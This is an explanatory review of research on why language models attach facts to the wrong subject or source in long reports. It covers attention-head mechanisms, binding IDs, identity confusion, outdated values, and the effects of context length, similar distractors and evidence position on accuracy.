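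Kukreja and colleagues traced how the irrelevant sentence affects the model. It does not appear to damage what the model knows about Germany, since the MLPs add the same associations to "Germany" with or without the sentence. However, they also add associations to "Computers".

Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The researchers call this parroting because it does not depend on a repeated cue. When they removed the cue from specially constructed prompts, these heads kept 7% to 26% of their copying effect, while induction heads kept at most 4%.

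Heads in the middle layers are more selective. The researchers picked out heads that focus on text containing the answer. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a right answer in a suitable sentence, and only about 1% to unrelated filler. A wrong answer of the right type, such as "Madrid" for a capital city, also attracted strong attention, even in a sentence that was not about capitals. This could matter for reports, because trial B's 31% is the right type of answer for a sentence about how far relapse fell in trial A.

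So the model still has its information about Germany, and some of its heads largely avoid the irrelevant sentence, yet "Berlin" loses support. To find where this happens, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average of [*a* × max(0, *d*₀ − *d*₁)]

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention from the end of the prompt that goes to the irrelevant text. *d*₀ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit without that text, and *d*₁ is its contribution with it. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the irrelevant text and its contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 for that example. A head scores zero if it puts no attention on the irrelevant text or if its contribution does not fall.

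The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. They split each one's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else, mainly the question. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the question contributed less to the second part.

One likely reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention that goes to "Computers" leaves less for the rest of the prompt. Neutral filler of the same length caused much of the same loss, so some of the effect seems to come from adding text, regardless of its content.

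The size of the effect also varied widely between models. With short irrelevant text, the direct support from a set of twenty intrusion heads fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL but by only 0.06 in Llama 3.1 8B. The right answer's logit fell by 1.45 in Llama, so most of that loss must have come from other heads or by less direct routes.

### Masking the intrusion heads

Deleting an intrusion head would also remove its useful contribution from the question. Kukreja and colleagues instead used a mask to block these heads from drawing on the irrelevant text at the point where the model forms its answer. Softmax then shares the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. If the irrelevant text had received a share *a* of the head's attention, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The head's output changes from *P* + *U* to *U*/(1 − *a*), so

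masked output − original output = −*P* + [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × *U*

The first term removes the contribution from the irrelevant text, and the second strengthens the rest. If *a* is 0.2, for example, *U* grows by 25%. The equation assumes that the information entering the head stays the same.

The researchers used simple factual questions to choose about ten attention heads in each of four base models, leaving out heads that help the model find answers in useful text. They then masked the same heads in four other tests. When they selected heads separately for each test, at least nine of the ten were the same.

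Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that a change restores. In the HotpotQA test, adding eight paragraphs lowered Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. Recovery was therefore 58%, or 29 of the 50 lost points.

| Test | Irrelevant material | Recovery with about ten heads masked | Recovery with the oracle patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Extra quantities and steps in maths problems | 57.3% | 96.7% |
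| GSM-IC | One sentence in a maths problem | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | Extra Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of other medical papers | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

The oracle patch replaces the residual stream at the end of the prompt, in one late layer, with the version from a prompt without the irrelevant text, and it does this for every token the model writes. Recovery can exceed 100% because the patched model sometimes does better than the original model did without the irrelevant text. The high recovery shows that most of the damage can be undone at that one position. The patch isn't a practical fix, though, because it requires a prompt without the irrelevant text, and anyone who had that prompt could use the model's answer to it instead.

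Using the mask requires access to the model's attention, paired prompts for choosing the heads, and someone to specify which part of the prompt to block, but it doesn't require a clean copy while the model is running. Specifying what to block is a serious obstacle in report writing, where useful and irrelevant evidence appear side by side. In a separate test, the prompt contained both an irrelevant passage and the answer, and the mask blocked twenty intrusion heads from attending to either. The right answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

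Recovery averaged 57%, but the results were uneven. An appendix to the paper gives a recovery of 45% on PubMedQA, rather than 63%, when averaged over the conditions in which all the methods could be compared. With two extra abstracts, masking made no difference in three of the four models. In Pythia, a single extra abstract raised accuracy slightly, and masking then lowered it by nine percentage points. Masking twenty heads instead of ten recovered only 30.5% on average across the tests, because the larger set included heads that the models need to process useful evidence.

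It is also unclear why masking ten heads makes so much difference. Masking ten heads chosen the same way raised the right answer's logit by only about 0.01 in Llama on simple factual prompts with short irrelevant text.

### Are entrainment heads and intrusion heads the same?

In Llama 3.1 8B, none of Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capital cities was among the top 20 intrusion heads. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of head are separate, because two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. The heads' positions in the model are better evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

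The two methods also used different criteria. The entrainment search selected heads whose removal widens the gap between the right answer and the distracting word, while the intrusion score identifies heads that attend to irrelevant text as their support for the right answer falls. The two sets of heads don't overlap, but their behaviours do, because intrusion heads also promote distracting words. No one has yet compared the intrusion heads with the shared entrainment heads that Liu and Chu or Zheng and Shi found, which would be a better test than using a set chosen for capital cities.

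The entrainment results seem more relevant to confusion between similar sources. A related fact such as "The capital of France is Paris" raises the right answer's logit, so the danger is that the wrong answer's logit rises more. A loss of support for the right answer better explains the harm done by text on an unrelated subject.

### Does the problem shrink in larger models?

The effect of model size depends on the kind of text in the prompt. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Including a false answer to the question raised that answer's logit, the model's raw score for it, by 9.69 in the smallest model but by only 2.30 in the largest. Including random words raised their logits by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. The researchers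 suggest that larger models are better at both rejecting false claims and copying patterns.

Liu and Chu found that entrainment to true sentences fell modestly in larger models, while entrainment to false ones rose slightly. That seems to conflict with the result for false answers, although one study scored single words and the other whole sentences. Liu and Chu also found that larger models gave a bigger boost to sentences on a similar topic to the added text that did not repeat it.

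Tests of leading models have given mixed results. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. The paper warns that a steady average can hide changes in individual answers, much as Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance by 38.3%. Neither result shows whether entrainment or intrusion heads are involved.

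### From short answers to long reports

The link between these mechanisms and false claims in long reports is an inference. Most of the work on attention heads used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and much of it scored only the next token. The irrelevant passages in Kukreja and colleagues' factual prompts were at most 300 tokens long, while the context window of a model writing a report can hold tens of thousands of tokens.

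Reading a figure from a source is also a different task from recalling a fact learned in training. A model can recall that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it may have to read trial A's 12% from a source in the same context window as trial B's 31%. Reporting the right figure for trial A also depends on binding, the model's internal record of which figure belongs to which trial.

HotpotQA and PubMedQA come closer, because the model has to pick out the right passages from among others. But Kukreja and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct and did not trace the wrong answers to their source.

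A more direct experiment would start with a misplaced figure in a real draft. Researchers could have the model rewrite the sentence many times, both with and without the source the figure came from. If the error were much rarer without the source, that would be good evidence of bleeding. With an open model, they could then put the source back and switch off the entrainment or intrusion heads to see whether either set was responsible.

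## Why a true fact gets attached to the wrong subject or source

A model writing about trial B must associate 31% with that trial and Source 2, and 12% with trial A and Source 1. Entrainment makes both figures more likely because both are in the context window, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. The model has to rely on binding, its record of which facts belong with which subjects and sources. Most research on binding uses short lists of made-up facts, which let researchers change one part of the record and see which answer the model gives.

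### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds the same abstract label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France get one label, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with Bob's label. Trial B and 31% would share a label in the same way.

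Under this account, the vector that the model stores for a country *a* in pair *k* is a sum:

stored vector = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

Here *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the label. A similar sum, with separate label vectors, represents people's names. To isolate the labels, the researchers averaged the vectors of many first countries, did the same for many second countries, and subtracted the first average from the second. The country terms cancel out, which leaves *b*(2) − *b*(1).

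Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the labels without changing the countries. If the account is right, the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters still answered according to the original text.

| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
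|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets made the labels match again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping one set therefore causes misattribution, because the model gives the wrong country even though the text still pairs everyone with the right one.

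Labels can also fail when they are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two options. In their account, a label depends on a pair's place in the order, not its content, so two trials would not get similar labels just because they test the same drug.

The experiments used only two or three pairs at a time, and the researchers found that the model used a different method to bind facts in one question-answering task.

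### Three ways to find the right item

A report may compare many more than three trials. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. Suppose the fourth and last group in a list is "Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves.

- The **positional** mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth group and takes the item from the fourth group.
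- The **lexical** mechanism looks for the group that contains "Tim" and takes the item bound to that name.
- The **reflexive** mechanism follows a stored pointer that leads directly to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?" A model reads from left to right, so the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that comes after it, and searching the names for tea would fail. Instead, the vector for "tea" holds a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it reads the question.

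All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two texts and copied a vector from one run into the other.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
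| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the first run. If the vector carries a position, "group 2", the answer should be "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

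The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the finished answer. To check, the researchers changed "pie" in the second text to "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. The model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the first text. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

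### What happens in the middle of a list

The researchers tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks: identifying which box an object was in, and identifying who played which music on which instrument. They ran two of the models on all ten of their tasks. The same pattern appeared in all of these tests.

With 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the model's answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The rest matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but clustered around the group the positional signal indicated. If the signal pointed to group 10, for example, the model might answer from group 9 or 11.

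Of the other two mechanisms, the lexical one mattered more when the answer came last in its group, as "31%" does in "trial B cut relapse by 31%". The reflexive one mattered more when the answer came first, as "trial B" would if the model had to name the trial that cut relapse by 31%.

The positional mechanism is probably compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, although the two appear to conflict. When the researchers altered the model's encoding of where two names stood in the text, effectively swapping their positions, the answers hardly changed. But this test left the stored labels unchanged, and a label could still record that a pair came second in the input.

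Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in an equation that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ × N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ × [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ × [*i* = *r*]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups *p*, *l* and *r*, and the *w* terms are their weights. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that is greatest for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive signals therefore each support exactly one group, while the positional signal also supports groups near *p*.

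The equation's probabilities scored an average of 0.95 for similarity to those of a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical. An equation that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The scores measure how similar the probabilities were during interventions, not the share of answers the equation predicted.

Interventions also put the mechanisms in conflict, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Without intervention, the model's accuracy on the box task was 98% in one of the tests. A mistake probably requires the sharper signals to fail. The researchers caused this failure by copying names or pointers that matched nothing in the first text. The model then relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the group that position indicated.

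Longer text seems to make such failures more likely. The researchers inserted filler between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time and about 10,000 in total, made up of remarks such as "this is a known fact" that contained nothing to bind. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied slightly more on position, although the positional signal also became less precise. In the first half of the list, that signal nearly disappeared for every group except the first. Real sources have other names and figures in those gaps, which should make binding harder.

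### An example with ten similar trials

Suppose the context window lists ten trials of the same drug, A to J, each with its own figure for the fall in relapse, and the model is writing about trial F. The table shows the equation's results for invented signal strengths. The positional signal adds 3 to trial F's score and progressively less to trials listed farther from it, with a σ of 1.5. In the last column, the lexical signal also works and adds 4 to trial F's score alone. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

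| Trial whose figure the model writes | Score from position | Probability, position only | Probability, position and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (correct) | 3.00 | 36.4% | 96.9% |
| E or G | 2.40 each | 20.0% each | 1.0% each |
| D or H | 1.23 each | 6.2% each | 0.3% each |
| C or I | 0.41 each | 2.7% each | 0.1% each |
| B or J | 0.09 each | 2.0% each | 0.1% each |
| A | 0.01 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The name cuts the error rate from about 64% to 3%, but with or without it, about 63% of the errors come from trials E and G. If the model chose among the nine wrong trials at random, those two would account for only 22%.

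This implies that misplaced figures in real drafts should come from neighbouring sources in the context window more often than chance would produce, which could be tested. The order of sources there may differ from their order in the finished report. The lexical signal may also be less reliable for trials, because "trial E" and "trial F" differ by only one letter, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct names such as Ann and Pete.

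### Is a citation one more attribute?

Most of the ten tasks used groups of three, such as a person, an object and the room where the person put it. A trial, its result and its source are also a group of three. If models retrieve citations the way they retrieve rooms in these tasks, they could state the right result but cite the wrong source.

This is an inference, because none of the ten tasks includes citation markers. The experiments also placed each item next to the others in its group, whereas in a report's source material, "Source 2" might appear once, at the top of a long document, and apply to every fact below it. The model would have to link that label to facts thousands of tokens later, even after any passage in Source 2 that mentions trial A.

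### When two subjects share a name

Matching words alone can't separate two subjects with the same name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's lists of people, places and things that share a name. One asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. The models received passages about Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B described a single senator who served in 1929–30 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 named both men and gave the correct dates for each.

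The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 on whether they gave each fact with a name that identified its subject. The five models averaged 0.70 to 0.80 with one passage, but only 0.23 to 0.47 with passages about several subjects that shared a name. Some of this drop came from omissions, since a model that mentions only Felix Grundy loses marks even if it doesn't mix him up with anyone else.

Lee, Ye and Choi read 600 answers and found none that swapped two subjects' facts while naming both subjects in full. The models they tested are now old and the passages were only 100 words long, but the result suggests that using full names gives some protection. An answer that says only "Senator Grundy" can merge two people's careers without any sentence looking wrong.

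A shared name can also override evidence that two people are different. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether pairs of names in records of the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five pairs had identical names but referred to different people. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 decisions right, as expected, since identical names can't distinguish two people. Given descriptions from the sources, they got 24 right and declined to decide the remaining one. But in the wider test, Qwen3 8B correctly separated ten pairs when it saw only the descriptions and wrongly merged them when it also saw the names.

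An apparent mix-up of this kind led to a lawsuit. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Canada cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025 after organisers read online that he had been convicted of sexual offences. Google's AI summary had confused him with another man with the same last name and a criminal record, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026). Google changed the search results. The First Nation later apologised, and MacIsaac filed a defamation claim in Ontario in February 2026, the news outlet CKOM reports. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* puts the claim at $1.5 million.

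The case fits the pattern of a true fact attached to the wrong subject, although a web page could already have confused the two men. Other false accusations may not involve merged identities. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. A model could make that error by misreading a page about the right publisher.

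### When a new value replaces an old one

A figure can belong to the right subject but be out of date. If an interim report on trial A gave a 15% fall in relapse and the final report gave 12%, a draft might present 15% as the final result. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) compares this kind of problem to reading a patient's blood pressure from a log that gives 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge.

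In one test, a model read values for 46 categories, such as tools and visual art, with each category's value replaced up to 400 times. It then had to give the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. They tended to come from just before the right value when there were few updates, and from further back when there were more. Telling the model to ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

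Wang and Sun also kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but less than 5% accurate with 46. Text length therefore can't explain the whole decline, although reporting 46 values is harder than reporting two.

One proposed cause of misattribution is that standard attention cannot switch off outdated entries (*Learning to Forget*, 2026). An attention head can give an old entry very little weight, but the entry stays available while it is in the context window.

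Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% for both to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Few reports contain hundreds of versions of one figure, so the 6% error rate with three values is more relevant to them. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 handled the latest values almost as well as the first, while OpenAI's o1 was excellent at the first values and very poor at the latest.

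The researchers classified 9,753 errors on the latest value:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| An earlier value from the same category | 56.1% |
| No value given | 42.5% |
| A value from another category | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.2% |
| A partly correct value | 0.7% |

Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that invented values became common when there were very many updates. The studies also differ on which old values appear in wrong answers. Chattaraj and Raj found that, with three values per category, wrong answers came mostly from the start of the sequence, which doesn't fit a simple rule that errors come from the nearest neighbouring value.

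The 0.7% may understate how often models move a value from one subject to another, because the test's categories were very different and "hammer" is an unlikely answer to a question about visual art. In contrast, 12% and 31% are both plausible results for either trial. If the model searches for "relapse fell" and gives too little weight to the trial's name, the two results could interfere with each other as an old and a new value in one category do. Repeating the test with the same kind of value in every category, such as percentages, would show how often that happens.

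## How the amount, similarity and position of material affect errors

When a model writes about one trial, the system can supply a few sources on that trial or everything it has collected. Extra sources may contain a fact the report needs, but they also add figures that the model could put in the wrong sentence. A source on a nearly identical trial is riskier than one on an unrelated subject. Some models also use evidence less reliably when it is in the middle of a long context window.

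### How attention spreads over more text

An attention head scores each item in the window, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the relevant item scores 5 and every distractor, meaning text that doesn't help with the passage being written, scores 0. With *N* distractors, the relevant item's share of the attention is

share = e⁵ / (e⁵ + *N*)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the share falls quickly as *N* grows.

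| Distractors | Relevant item's share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

Similar distractors do more damage. A distractor that scores 4 takes about as much attention as 55 that score 0, because e⁴ is about 55. If ten of the 100 distractors scored 4, the relevant item's share would fall from 60% to 19%.

Trained models may not follow this arithmetic, because their scores aren't fixed. A model could learn to score relevant items higher in longer texts, and a score of 7.3 would keep the share at 60% among 1,000 distractors. Models also have many heads in many layers, so information that one head misses can arrive through another. The chance of a right answer can also be higher than the 13% share, because the other 87% may be spread over a thousand items that support no particular wrong answer.

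Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analysed a case in which distractors' scores vary along a bell curve. The main danger is then the highest-scoring distractor, and more distractors mean more chances of a very high score. In a simple version, the model answers correctly only if the relevant item gets at least half the attention. It can't do so if any distractor outscores it, so

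accuracy ≤ *p*ᴺ

where *p* is the chance that a single distractor scores lower than the relevant item. If the relevant item scores three standard deviations above the average distractor, *p* is 0.99865. Accuracy can then be no higher than 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. Raising the item's score to four standard deviations lifts the second limit to 97%, so a model that separates relevant text slightly better can cope with far more of it. The researchers present the theorem as a diagnostic, not as a way to predict a particular model's accuracy.

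### What happens when an agent searches more

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured citation accuracy in web-based research reports. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then tested each citation in three ways:

- **Working link:** the page opens.
- **Relevance:** the page covers the same topic as the claim.
- **Factual support:** the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

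A language model judged relevance and factual support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate the test of factual support. For the 11 GPT, Claude and Gemini models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the test of factual support. The three open-weight models scored 24% to 51% on that test, and at most 40% of their attempts produced a cited report.

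The researchers then gave two of the models different limits on the number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a search. The table shows the percentage of citations with factual support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

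Factual support fell by 61.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Opus 4.6. Just over half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% for both models, so a reader who clicked a citation would nearly always find a page on the right topic.

Context bleeding would produce this pattern, since a figure from trial B often appears beside a citation to a page about the same drug. But the experiment doesn't isolate bleeding, because more searching also changes what the model writes. A report written after two tool calls might say only that a drug reduces relapse, while one written after 150 might compare doses and subgroups, and those claims are harder to support. A failed citation also doesn't show whether the claim came from another source, came from the model's training or was made up.

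The scoring method could add to the fall. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. If reports based on more searching have longer passages between citations, the program will check more sentences against pages that the model cited only for a later sentence.

Some of the scores may also be based on few citations. For example, Opus 4.6's scores at 10 tool calls, 92.3% for relevance and 74.4% for factual support, would match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. The broad decline is more convincing than the small differences between neighbouring rows.

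Onweller and colleagues hypothesize that models that cite more tend to be less accurate because of "attention dilution", but they did not measure attention. They also call the results of the tool-call experiment strong evidence of information overload, which is too strong a claim for the experiment's design. A better test would hold the outline and the necessary evidence constant and vary only the number of other sources in the context window.

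### Length without distracting content

Long inputs can cause errors even when they contain nothing to confuse the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split test problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between them. They separately asked the model to copy the evidence and question, to check that it could still find them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied both exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

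The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried blank space. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| Maths problems | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

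Most of the changes are small, and Gemini got better at maths. Claude's score on multiple-choice questions, however, fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Claude may have stopped giving answers in the expected form. Claude's programming results also match its results on an adding task at every length, which suggests a copying error in the paper.

Du and colleagues also report a similar drop when they blocked the model from attending to the filler, which left the distance between the evidence and the question as the only difference from the short version. None of these errors is context bleeding, because blank space has no facts to misplace. They matter for reports because a model with a very long input may misuse the right source even when the other sources have little influence.

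### Similar sources are riskier than unrelated ones

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on questions about a sentence hidden in a long text. In one test, the models had to say what writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The right answer was to write every week. The researchers then inserted up to four similar sentences, drawn from a set that covered a professor's advice, a classmate's worst advice, advice from high school, and advice the narrator no longer believed.

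The sentences added in these tests each contain a plausible answer that belongs to a different person, time or opinion, so they resemble the material that causes misattribution in reports. Adding one lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer texts. In one set of tests, the sentences about the worst advice and the high-school advice turned up most often in wrong answers. Claude models more often responded that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

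Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in passages from a novel, along with several decoys that had the same wording but different values. GPT-4o answered all ten questions correctly with 100 surrounding sentences, and eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. In all six errors, it gave a decoy's value rather than inventing one. The test is too small to show how accuracy depends on length.

A longer text usually contains more similar items, so the researchers also ran a test with the length fixed at about 20,000 tokens. The model had to find one record among 300 and answer a question from it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of surrounding record.

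| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100 | 100 |
| Same field, different kind of fact | 100 | 100 |
| Same format, different subject | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Subjects with the same surname | 100 | 98.3 |

Records in the same format caused the most errors, although only Claude's drop was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2 percentage points). Sharing a surname did little harm, perhaps because the subjects still had different first names. Evidence stores often put every extract in the same format, which could make trials A and B harder to distinguish than they were on the original web pages.

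Better search doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) supports an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong search systems distract models more than those from weak ones. A strong system ranks passages by how well they seem to fit the question, so the irrelevant ones it returns tend to resemble relevant ones. When searching for trial A's results, it might return trial B's, whereas a weaker system might return an unrelated page.

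### When random documents seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reports that adding random, irrelevant documents to the ones a search had returned almost always raised accuracy. The largest gain was 7 percentage points, a relative increase of 35%, when the search had returned four documents. Reddit posts had a similar effect, and sentences made of random words helped at least one model.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and then looked for its cause. They first tested Llama 2, which was 56.5% accurate when given only a document containing the answer. The table shows how accuracy changed with 14 extra documents.

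| Extra documents | Right document first | In the middle | Last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, without the answer | 25.9% | 23.1% | 41.4% |
| Random | 35.5% | 33.7% | 58.7% |

Similar documents did more harm than random ones in every position. Random documents helped only when the right document came last.

Even that benefit came mostly from how the original study set up its test. The model was instructed to answer in no more than five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if it couldn't find an answer. The program also cut off every answer after 15 tokens. With only the right document in the prompt, Llama 3 usually produced blanks and a fragment of the instructions instead of an answer. Adding random documents made this less common, so accuracy rose.

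Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, removed the "NO-RES" instruction and the five-token limit, and allowed answers of up to 100 tokens. The table compares accuracy with the right document alone and with 14 random documents added. These tests used an uncompressed version of Llama 2, so its starting score is slightly higher than before.

| Model | Original set-up, alone | Original set-up, 14 added | Revised set-up, alone | Revised set-up, 14 added |
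|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

In the revised set-up, random documents lowered every model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points when the instruction was worded differently, so random documents may still help slightly in some conditions. The revised tests also didn't include the search results that produced the original 35% gain. Even so, this evidence doesn't justify adding random documents to a report writer's context window.

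### Where the evidence sits

The effect of position varies between models and tasks. Chroma placed a sentence at 11 points in a text and found that position made no notable difference when the text contained no similar sentences. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) set a harder test. They added invented facts to novels by Balzac and asked 30 questions about them, varying both the length of the text and the position of the facts.

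Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled at least 98% of the facts on average, and position made little difference. GPT-5 mini averaged 96% but fell to 89% at its maximum input length of 272,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79% and fell to 68% at about 175,000 tokens. When a question required an inference, Haiku's accuracy dropped to nearly 50% for facts in the middle of the text.

The researchers also scattered ten facts through texts of the maximum length. GPT-5 mini recalled all ten when most were near the beginning or end, and none when they clustered around the middle. Position seems a simpler explanation for this than Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's, which is that the evidence was dispersed, because the model failed when the facts were close together. Haiku's results support their view better, because its inferences also failed when the facts were near the two ends. However, the researchers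 tested each arrangement only once per instruction, and ten answers about the same text are not independent results.

At GPT-5 mini's maximum length, telling the model not to make things up raised its score for avoiding fabrication from 73% to 90% but cut its recall of facts from 89% to 72%. In a report, that could mean fewer false figures but more false claims that a trial did not report a result.

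The amount of relevant text also affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) gave seven models about 20,000 tokens of distractors and one document containing the answer. For questions about general knowledge, this document was a single sentence, a paragraph, or that paragraph with the four on either side. When the document was shorter, accuracy was lower and depended more on the document's position. Models used short documents most reliably near the beginning of the input.

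Without distractors, accuracy was about the same for short and long documents, so the short ones contained enough information. Some of the longer ones also repeated the answer, which could explain part of their advantage when distractors were present. Even so, an extract consisting only of "relapse fell 31%" may be easier to overlook, and easier to assign to the wrong trial, than the paragraph it came from.

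Position in the output can matter too. In long summaries of long documents, hallucinations tend to cluster towards the end. This could be because the context window by then contains the model's own draft as well as the sources, or because the model has reached less familiar or less well-supported material. The biography test in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found no such decline in accuracy, although its texts were only a few hundred words long.

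### Have the effects shrunk in newer models?

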